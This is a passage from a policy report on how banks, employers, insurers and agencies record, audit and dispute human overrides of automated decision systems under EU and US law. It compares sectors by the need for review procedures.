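Article 172(3) of Regulation 575/2013, quoted in the European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Question ID 2019_5029* (2019), requires these banks to document when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the grading process, and who approves it. They must record each override and the staff responsible, and later analyse how the overridden loans performed, both overall and for each person who made the changes. The rule is still in force, as the 2024 amendments on EUR-Lex changed only the first paragraph of Article 172. They also require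 the EBA to draft standards by 10 July 2026 for how supervisors assess the integrity of the grading process.

The EBA's guidelines, which appear in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), distinguish overrides of inputs from overrides of outputs. An analyst who corrects a company's revenue from €2 million to €20 million has found a problem in the data. If she leaves the data alone but improves the model's grade because the company has just won a large contract, the model may lack a relevant fact. Frequent overrides of either kind point to a fault, which the bank would fix in the data if analysts are changing inputs and in the model if they are changing outputs.

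The performance analysis compares the model's and the analysts' predictions with what happened. Suppose the model puts 2,000 borrowers in a grade where 4% normally default within a year, and analysts move them all to a grade where 1% do. The model's grade implies 80 defaults and the analysts' grade implies 20. If 50 borrowers default, the analysts were right that the model was too pessimistic, but they overcorrected. The bank that submitted the question to the EBA described the same pattern as a distortion that needs adjustment.

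The EBA answered that banks should generally calibrate their default estimates using the grades after overrides. In the example, the 50 defaults would count towards the better grade and raise its estimated risk. The capital calculation then reflects the analysts' mistakes as well as the model's. The bank also has to keep the original grades to find out how well the model performs alone.

Judging one analyst is much harder. If she upgraded 40 of these borrowers and none defaulted, she may have been lucky. Even if the model's 4% estimate was right for all of them, there would be about a 20% chance of seeing no defaults. A bank can look at her record over several years, but it shouldn't reward or discipline her based on 40 loans.

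#### The change in US guidance

US regulators used to recommend a similar analysis. Their 2011 guidance (FDIC copy, 2024) advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. According to the guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the model's performance, often suggested that the model needed revision.

The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) never mentions overrides. US banks can still analyse their overrides, but the new guidance no longer specifically advises them to. It still recommends comparing outputs with real outcomes. It sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI, AI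 agents and simple arithmetic like Robodebt's averaging. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The European analysis works because the bank can see whether its borrowers repay or default. This lets it learn whether its staff were right to approve a loan the system advised against, but usually not whether they were right to refuse one it recommended, because the bank can't observe repayment by applicants it rejected.

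Suppose a system recommends refusing 300 applicants. Loan officers approve 40 of them anyway, and 38 repay. The system was wrong about those 38, but this doesn't mean it was wrong about 95% of the 300, because the officers probably chose the 40 with the strongest evidence in their favour. Nobody knows whether the other 260 would have repaid, so the share of the 300 who would have defaulted could be anywhere from 0.7% (2 people) to 87% (262).

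Updating a model using data from only approved borrowers can make this problem worse. If officers approve people with low incomes only when they have large savings, few of those borrowers will default. A model that has income data but no savings data may then learn that lending to people with low incomes is safe, and start recommending loans to those who have little savings.

The random approvals suggested earlier for arbitration would help show what happens to people the bank would normally refuse. A bank that assigns files to officers at random can also compare lenient officers with strict ones, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. If the lenient officers approve 10% more applicants and most of the additional borrowers repay, the strict officers are probably refusing too many people.

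Credit bureau data may show whether rejected applicants repaid other lenders. But applicants who found another loan may be safer borrowers than those who did not, and a small car loan is a poor test of whether someone could have repaid a mortgage. These records are useful for finding possible mistakes, but they cannot show whether every rejected applicant would have repaid.

### When the override rate changes

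Loan defaults can take years to appear, but a bank can calculate its override rate every month. Suppose staff usually override 8% of outputs, but in a month with 1,000 cases they override 110 (11%) instead of the expected 80.

The *standard error* measures how much the monthly rate would typically vary by chance if the true rate stayed at 8%. It is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.86 percentage points. A rise of 3 points is therefore about 3.5 standard errors. If the cases are independent, chance alone would produce such a rise in fewer than one month in a thousand, so the bank should investigate.

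The same rise at a branch with 50 cases would mean little, because the standard error there is 3.8 points. A bank that monitors many branches also needs a stricter threshold, because investigating every rise of two standard errors at 50 branches would lead to about one false alarm a month.

Something probably changed, but the calculation doesn't show what, because several causes would produce the same 11%. The bank needs a different check for each cause.

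| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| A software update made the outputs worse | Run the same old cases through both versions |
| Some input data are missing or wrong | Compare this month's inputs with last month's and with the original documents |
| More cases of a difficult type arrived | Calculate the override rate separately for each type |
| A few reviewers changed their behaviour | Compare reviewers who received cases at random |
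| Managers changed the policy | See whether the rise began on the day of the new instructions |
| A new form counts small edits as overrides | Recount both months using one definition |
| The model no longer fits current conditions | Compare its recent predictions with outcomes, or with blind expert reviews |

The mix of cases is worth checking early because the check takes minutes. If staff normally override 6% of outputs for employed applicants and 16% for self-employed ones, the overall rate is 8% when a fifth of applicants are self-employed. If that share rises to half, the overall rate becomes 11%, although neither the system nor the staff has changed. The bank may still want to know why the system does worse with self-employed applicants, but it doesn't need to look for a new fault.

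Someone should also read the reasons for the 110 overrides. If 30 of them mention income missing from one payroll company's files, the bank can probably find the fault that day. It should group applicants' complaints by the error they report, because ten complaints about the same wrong court record are better evidence of a fault than ten unrelated ones.

A sudden fall in the rate deserves the same attention because a low rate doesn't prove that the system is good, as the earlier example of three reviewers showed.

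### Why agreed cases need audits

None of this monitoring finds cases where the person and the system make the same mistake. In the 1,000-case example used to compare authority rules, both were wrong in 15 of the 780 cases where they agreed.

A deployer can look for such errors by checking a random sample of the agreed cases. With 15 errors among the 780 cases, a sample of 100 drawn without repeats has about an 87% chance of including at least one.

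The auditor also has to recognise the error. If she spots 80% of the wrong decisions she sees, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 79%. She should judge the case before seeing the earlier answers and, where possible, collect new evidence. If the system and the reviewer both relied on a forged payslip, an auditor who reads only the payslip will probably make the same mistake, but a phone call to the employer could expose the forgery.

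A small sample gives the deployer only a rough estimate of how common errors are. If the auditor finds 2 errors in her sample of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, or between 2 and 55 of the 780 cases. Even if she finds none, there could plausibly be as many as about 23. The deployer can narrow the range by combining several months of results, provided the system and the procedure haven't changed much.

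At 20 minutes a case, 100 audits take about 33 hours. A deployer that can't spend that long on audits every month could sample more heavily where mistakes are likely or would do the most harm, such as rejections that a reviewer approved within seconds. It should still include some ordinary cases, because nobody can predict every kind of mistake. When it estimates the overall error rate, it has to correct for having sampled the risky cases more often.

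### The danger of retraining on overrides

Once a deployer has thousands of overrides, it may want to retrain the system on them. Many will be wrong, even though each looks like a correction from an expert.

In the 1,000-case example, the system was right in 135 of the 220 disagreements and the person in 85. If the person always prevails and the deployer retrains on the final decisions, most of the overrides will teach the system a mistake. A system that learned to reproduce all 1,000 decisions would be right in 850 of them instead of 900. It would also agree with the person every time, so the override rate on these cases would fall from 22% to zero, and a manager who judged the system by that rate would think it had improved.

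Retraining on cases where the reviewer agreed with the system can also reinforce errors. If a reviewer accepts a wrong output because she trusts the software, her decision labels that output as correct in the training data.

Staff incentives can push the errors in one direction. The FDIC copy of the 2011 guidance warns that users are less likely to challenge an output that gives them an advantage. A loan officer who earns a commission on every approved loan may contest refusals and overlook bad approvals. Retraining on her overrides would make the system more lenient, regardless of whether the loans were repaid.

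A safer approach is to use overrides to decide which cases to investigate. The deployer can have independent experts judge a sample of disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the system, or wait for reference outcomes where they exist. For disputed cases, only the checked answers should go into the training data, along with a representative sample of ordinary cases. Without the ordinary cases, the system may improve on the unusual cases that people dispute and get worse on the rest.

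Before launch, the deployer should compare the old and new versions on checked cases that were not used in retraining. An average can hide new mistakes, so the deployer should also list the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If 200 loan decisions improve and 50 get worse, it matters whether the 50 are spread across different kinds of applicants or nearly all involve self-employed women.

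Many faults do not require retraining. If a radiologist keeps dismissing alerts because the software doesn't have access to earlier X-rays, it needs that access. If the system flags too many cases, changing its threshold may be enough. If loan officers disagree with the system because the bank has never decided how much risk to accept, someone in charge has to decide before an engineer can build that limit into the model.

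### When disputes trigger duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires deployers and suppliers of high-risk AI systems to act on some of these patterns. It probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, because the definition in Osborne Clarke's text covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs, and Robodebt's averaging followed a fixed formula.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and pass on relevant information. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must without undue delay suspend use of the system and inform the supplier or distributor and the national supervisory authority. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

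Under Article 72, the supplier must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. This can reveal faults that individual employers may not notice. For example, if 30 employers each see two odd rejections a month, the supplier could find 60 cases with the same cause.

Article 73 requires the supplier to report *serious incidents* to the authorities. These include incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The supplier must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.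 The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the supplier, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The Act doesn't specify how many disputes make a cluster. The number matters less than whether the disputes share a cause and how that cause could affect people. For example, one death may be enough for a report, while a hundred complaints about a slow website may not be.

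Suppose an employer's recruiters override 40 low scores in October, all for applicants with foreign degrees, and the employer discovers that the software treats those degrees as missing. The employer should tell the supplier at once. If the fault is likely to exclude people because of their ethnic origin, there is also a strong case for suspending the system and informing the authority. The 40 applicants got a fair hearing because a recruiter intervened, but others may have lost a job in earlier months, when nobody overrode the scores. If those rejections broke EU discrimination law, the employer may have found a serious incident.

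A deployer could avoid debating the threshold each time by setting its own trigger, such as an investigation within two working days after three upheld disputes with the same cause. Without a trigger, it could settle each complaint separately and never count how many share a cause. Not knowing about the pattern would be a weak defence, since Article 26(5) requires monitoring, but an authority might struggle to prove what the deployer should have noticed.

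The duty to suspend can also cause harm, because some patients may wait longer for treatment if a hospital turns off software that finds strokes. Article 26(5) refers to suspending "the use of that system", so switching it off only for the affected group may not satisfy a strict reading. Before a dispute forces a suspension, a hospital therefore needs enough trained staff to work without the software.

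Retraining the hiring software too quickly could make it impossible to establish why the foreign degrees disappeared. When investigating a serious incident, the supplier must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, under Article 73(6). It should also save the old version, its settings and the disputed inputs before retraining, so that investigators can reproduce the rejections.

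## Which sectors need dispute procedures first

The AI Act could help applicants rejected by faulty hiring software, but most of its duties don't apply to such software until December 2027. Airline pilots, by contrast, have had a binding rule on collision warnings since 2003. Past accidents, older laws and political bargaining have all affected which sectors got duties first, so the order doesn't necessarily match where people need them most.

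### Where the law already requires a procedure

The table shows the duties that one important law in each sector imposes as of December 2026. "Detection" means that the law makes disagreements visible, for example by requiring a second judgement. A dash means that a duty is absent or unconfirmed. Other laws may add rights, as the GDPR does for people affected by solely automated decisions.

| Sector and law | Detection | Recording | Review on request | External appeal | Date |
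|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: ICAO's rules on collision warnings | — | — | — | — | 27 November 2003 |
| Automated driving: UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes | Yes | — | — | In force |
| Bank credit models: EU Regulation 575/2013 | Overrides only | Yes | — | — | In force |
| Medical imaging: AI Act | — | Event logs | — | — | 2 August 2028 |
| Health insurance: Medicare Advantage rules | — | — | Yes | Yes, automatic | In force |
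| Biometric identification: AI Act | Two separate checks | Event logs and verifiers' identities | — | — | 2 December 2027 |
| Employment, including hiring: Colorado's Act | — | Yes, kept for three years | If commercially reasonable | — | 1 January 2027 |
| Discipline and dismissal: California's SB 947 | A person must corroborate the output | — | — | Complaint to the Labor Commissioner | 1 July 2027 |
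| Platform work: EU Platform Work Directive | — | Written reasons | Yes | — | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Online moderation: Digital Services Act | — | — | Yes | Yes, not binding | In force |
| Public benefits: AI Act | — | Event logs | — | — | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for many older systems |

No row in the table has all four. EU banks must record when an analyst departs from the model's output, but the same rule doesn't entitle the borrower to a review. Medicare Advantage patients can appeal to an outside reviewer, but they may never learn that a nurse at the insurer disagreed with the software, even though that disagreement could be their best evidence.

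The aviation row is empty because the rule there already requires pilots to follow the warning. There would be no time to hear an appeal in the 35 seconds before two aircraft meet.

### Why the dates differ

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Annex III covers biometrics, employment and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and credit assessment, according to The National Law Review (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

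Modulos (2026), a company that sells compliance software, explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A supplier that launches a hiring filter in November 2027 can therefore avoid the duties for years, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must comply at once. The first supplier also has a reason not to redesign its filter, even if disputes have shown it to be faulty.

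Public authorities must make their existing high-risk systems compliant by 2 August 2030, including systems they have not modified. FPF (2026) gives a later deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of certain large EU information systems.

Aircraft and cars are largely outside this timetable. Article 2(2), in Osborne Clarke's text, applies only a few of the Act's articles to products listed in Section B of Annex I, which includes both. A&O Shearman (2026) notes that the Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors.

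Medical devices are in Section A, so the Act applies to them more fully, but hospitals don't yet know exactly how. Article 2(13) allows limits on suppliers' duties, including logging and human oversight, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits. A hospital that buys imaging software before then should use the contract to require the logs it wants.

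In the United States, California's privacy rules and Colorado's Act both apply from 1 January 2027. According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the court order delaying enforcement in Colorado covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on the request to block the Act. A landlord who ignores a request for human review in January may therefore never face state enforcement for it, even if Colorado wins.

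#### California's rule on dismissals

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), keeps the bill's ban on disciplining or dismissing an employee based solely on an automated system. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

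The employee receives a written notice and may ask for a description of the data about him that the system used. The law does not give him a second review, but once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though a court can also award damages.

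The check may be weak, because the reviewer can corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. The June version of the bill required an independent investigation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The analysis describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. A manager who watched the video might see the other car, but one who looked only at the braking data would probably confirm the mistake.

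### Who is left out

Colorado's Act lists public benefits and essential government services among the decisions it covers, but it probably doesn't bind state and local governments. The state's Department of Law only encourages them to comply voluntarily, according to Mondaq (2026). Paying a company to run the software would not change this, because the October draft of the rules treats whoever makes the decision as the deployer. If a county cuts a woman's benefits, she has to rely on older appeal rights. California's privacy rules don't help benefits claimants either, because they apply to businesses.

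PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, reports that Colorado's Act generally exempts certain healthcare organisations but still requires them to explain automated decisions about financial assistance and tell patients how to request human review. It also reports that medical devices under federal oversight are exempt from certain requirements. Under the Act, a patient could therefore request human review if software refused her a discount on her hospital bill, but probably not if it missed a tumour on her scan.

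California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. This puts a professional in charge, but it doesn't by itself give patients a way to dispute the professional's decisions.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also excludes content moderation, so it gives users no equivalent of the EU's two-stage complaint procedure.

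SB 947 applies to public and private employers but doesn't protect job applicants or independent contractors. A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have protected both groups, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). SB 947 therefore doesn't protect a contract driver in California if an app closes his account, whereas the Platform Work Directive entitles a driver in the EU to a review.

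### Where the need is greatest

Six criteria help to show where people most need a procedure, whatever the law says:

- *severity*: how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone
- *reversibility*: whether a later correction would undo the harm
- *time to intervene*: how long anyone has before the harm occurs
- *number of people*: how many one fault could affect
- *ability to object*: whether the affected person can notice a mistake and challenge it
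- *later truth*: whether anyone will eventually learn which decision was right

Under Colorado's October draft, some of these helped determine when a company owed someone a review. According to Mondaq, they included the size of the harm and whether it could be reversed. The draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable if the decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as food or shelter. The company could rebut that presumption, for example by showing that a review could not change the outcome. But the draft's factors concern one person's case, and Mondaq's summary includes no factor for how many other people the same fault may have harmed.

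The criteria give different answers in four cases. In the first, an agency's software reports that a woman has undeclared income and recommends stopping her benefit of €900 a month. In the second, a hiring filter ranks 1,000 applicants for a manager who opens only the top 50 files. In the third, software flags a screening scan that a radiologist would clear. In the fourth, a collision warning contradicts a controller.

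The scores below run from 1 to 3, with 3 for the greatest need. They are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them.

| Criterion | Benefits cut | Hiring filter | Cancer scan | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard to reverse | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Little time to intervene | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One fault affects many people | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
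| Hard to notice and object | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Truth may stay hidden | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| **Total if severity, reversibility and time count triple** | 27 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| **Total if severity and number of people count triple** | 25 | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| **Total if ability to object and later truth count triple** | 19 | 26 | 24 | 22 |

The benefits cut scores 2 for reversibility because the agency can repay the money but can't restore a home the woman has lost. The hiring filter scores 1 for severity because one rejection usually costs one opportunity. A collision ranks low on the number of people affected because it normally involves two aircraft, while a faulty income calculation can produce hundreds of thousands of debts.

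The cases score almost the same when all the criteria have equal weight. The collision warning ranks first if urgency and irreversible harm matter most, the benefits cut ranks first if severe harm to many people matters most, and the hiring filter ranks first if hidden mistakes matter most. The cancer scan ranks second under all three weightings.

Small changes to the scores can also change the ranking. If many employers use the same filter, it could shut someone out of a whole occupation and might deserve a severity score of 2. It would then tie with the benefits cut when severity and number of people count triple. An agency should fix the weights before it scores its own systems, so that it cannot choose weights that put an inconvenient system last.

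A case can also score high without needing a new procedure. Aviation already has a rule, although pilots often don't follow it, and many breast screening programmes already have arbiters. Of the four cases, the benefits cut and the hiring filter therefore need new procedures most. Benefits claimants can often appeal, but the money may stop first, and in Robodebt the agency disregarded the tribunal's decisions. Most applicants whose files nobody opens have no reason to suspect a mistake.

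Of these two, the benefits cut should probably come first because a wrong decision can leave someone unable to pay for food or rent. A legislator who cares more about mistakes that nobody would otherwise discover could reasonably start with hiring.

### Matching the procedure to the case

The criteria are more useful for choosing a procedure than for producing a single ranking. A collision warning and a benefits cut need different procedures, even if their total scores are similar.

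| Situation | Sectors | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to act | Aviation, automated driving | A fixed authority rule and an automatic record |
| Hours or days to settle two judgements of the same evidence | Medical imaging | Arbitration |
| Possible detention or accusation | Biometric identification | Two approvals, with evidence that does not depend on the face |
| Loss of income or care that someone already has | Public benefits, health insurance, dismissal, platform work | A paused decision, a review and then an outside appeal |
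| Refusal of something new | Hiring, bank credit | A quick review before the opportunity goes, and audits of refusals |
| Many decisions that are easy to reverse | Online moderation | A free complaint, then an outside body |

A fixed rule works only if everyone involved follows the same one, as the collision over Überlingen showed. The driver of an automated car therefore has to know before setting off what happens if she grabs the wheel. The car's recorder can help investigators reconstruct a crash, but it can't settle the conflict in time to prevent one.

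Arbitration suits a disputed cancer scan because a short delay does little harm and a third reader can examine the same images. It suits a benefits cut less well if the dispute is about a missing payslip. A third official with the same incomplete file could repeat the mistake, so the claimant has to be able to add the payslip.

#### What it costs to keep paying

Pausing a benefits cut during a review means paying some people who aren't entitled to the money. Suppose 1,000 claimants ask for a review, the agency was wrong about 200 of them, and each review takes 45 days. At €900 a month, each claimant receives €1,350 during the pause. The 800 whose cuts were correct receive €1.08 million in total. If the agency recovers 70% of this, it loses €324,000, or €1,620 for each of the 200 people the pause protects, plus the cost of recovering the money.

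That seems a reasonable price for preventing an eviction, but it depends on the share of wrong decisions. If only 20 of the 1,000 cuts were wrong, the cost would be about €20,000 for each person protected, and a faster review would help more than a long pause. The agency could also check for simple errors before it announces the cut, and not require claimants who lose the review to repay the 45 days of payments.

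The case for a pause is stronger for ongoing medical treatment because money paid later can't replace missed care. The law could also limit what a patient owes for the extra days of care if she loses the dispute.

#### Looking where nobody complains

The hiring filter needs a different approach because the applicant may not know what to dispute and the manager hasn't formed a view. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) divides such a system into five stages: extracting facts from CVs, converting them into a form the computer can compare, scoring, shortlisting and the final decision. In this design, people make only the final decision. If the software misses a degree at the first stage, that can lower the applicant's score and keep her off the shortlist before a recruiter sees her name.

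The employer may not be able to find the cause alone. Punzi and colleagues examine systems that a supplier builds on another company's language model. The model's developer may not give the supplier enough technical information, which leaves the employer with less information to oversee the system and the applicant with less to challenge a decision. Several of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the team developed its checklist for such systems with the bank's staff but has not yet tested it empirically.

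Employers can at least open some of the files the filter ranked low. If 48 of the 950 unopened files are from suitable applicants, a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 about 96%. At five minutes a file, the larger sample takes five hours. Employers should do this before the interviews, while they can still invite the people they find.

The check should also include some high scores. Nobody complains about an undeserved high score, but a better candidate can lose an interview because of it. The California committee's analysis cites the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who consistently got high scores from a hiring tool even though she answered its prompt by reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

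### The debate over early mandates

Colorado's experience supports those who want legislators to wait. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, also seen in the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Any company that had prepared for the 2024 law had to revise its plans.

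But people can design a dispute procedure without predicting how AI will develop. Medicare's independent reviewer asks whether the plan should cover the treatment, regardless of whether a nurse or a program recommended refusing it. Duties tied to the decision, such as giving reasons and letting someone reverse it, should therefore stay useful longer than duties tied to a particular technology.

#### Cost

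Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, warned that small businesses might give up AI tools or leave the state, while large companies could absorb the cost. He also objected that small companies would struggle to find an independent reviewer and that detailed review records could expose companies to lawsuits. AFSA (2026) asked for nine to twelve months without penalties for lenders acting in good faith.

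These are good arguments for adjusting the duties to the size of the company and the harm. Mondaq reports that the October draft did some of this by making a company's size and capacity factors in whether a review was reasonable, and by allowing outside reviewers. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules let lenders use their existing federal notices if these meet the state's requirements, so lenders may also be able to avoid sending duplicate letters.

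Delaying dispute procedures affects lenders and borrowers differently. A lender can estimate what it will spend on reviewers, but a borrower refused a loan because of someone else's debt may not know how much the mistake harmed her. Giving lenders a year to prepare may be fair, but those that reject applicants in the meantime could at least keep the evidence and correct obvious errors.

#### Delay

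Crenshaw argued that pausing decisions for a 45-day review could slow down hiring, and that a consumer could keep a decision on hold by submitting one correction after another. He asked for a reasonable limit on repeated requests. The limit of one pause per decision suggested earlier would prevent most of these repeated holds, with an exception for evidence the person could not have supplied before.

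The first problem matters less if legislators reserve long pauses for cases where people could lose income, housing or care, and give rejected applicants a quick check instead.

#### Human error

Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. If a law gives people the final decision, they could therefore replace correct outputs with their own mistakes, and the review would then bring no benefit.

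This is a good objection to mandatory human primacy but a much weaker one to a narrower check. SB 947 stops an employer from using an output to punish someone if nobody can corroborate it, but it does not require the employer to accept a manager's opinion in every case. A mistaken reviewer may let an employee keep a job he should lose, but that is usually easier to correct than a wrongful dismissal.

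There are exceptions, such as when a camera reports that a bus driver is falling asleep. The employer could probably take the driver off the road on full pay while someone watches the video. The benefit of review still depends on the reviewer's ability, so a mandate should require test cases or audits as well as a named reviewer.

#### Conflicting laws

A company that operates in several states must work with different definitions. If a recruiter sees an AI score but studies the whole application before deciding, California's privacy rules probably don't apply, while Colorado's may. Crenshaw proposed treating companies that comply with California's rules or the GDPR as compliant in Colorado too. This would save work, but the recruiter's applicants could lose Colorado's protection.

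A company can instead build one procedure that meets the strictest duty in each area. SB 947 makes this easier by exempting employers who give its notice from most of the similar notices required by other state laws, although businesses covered by the privacy rules must still follow those rules. But customers in other states then pay for the strictest state's requirements, which their own legislators never agreed to.

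The federal government could settle the conflict with a national standard, but so far it has mostly challenged state laws. The Legal 500 reports that the Department of Justice joined the case against Colorado's original Act in April 2026, after the president ordered it to set up a task force on AI litigation. Striking down the state laws would remove the differences between them, but it would also leave people with fewer rights.

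#### How narrow a first mandate should be

When Newsom vetoed the earlier California bill in October 2025, he objected that it required notices from employers who used "even the most innocuous tools". He wanted legislators to address specific misuse instead. SB 947 does this by focusing on discipline and dismissal.

Labour groups that supported the new bill cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and 20% of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. ResumeBuilder sells job-search services, so its survey is weak evidence of the exact share, but it suggests that a rule against letting AI decide alone would address an existing practice.

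Starting with dismissals makes sense because losing a job can do severe harm and the employer already has a personnel file to check. Business groups had complained that even the narrower bill regulated low-risk uses. But the compromise left out job applicants, who have the least chance of noticing a mistake.
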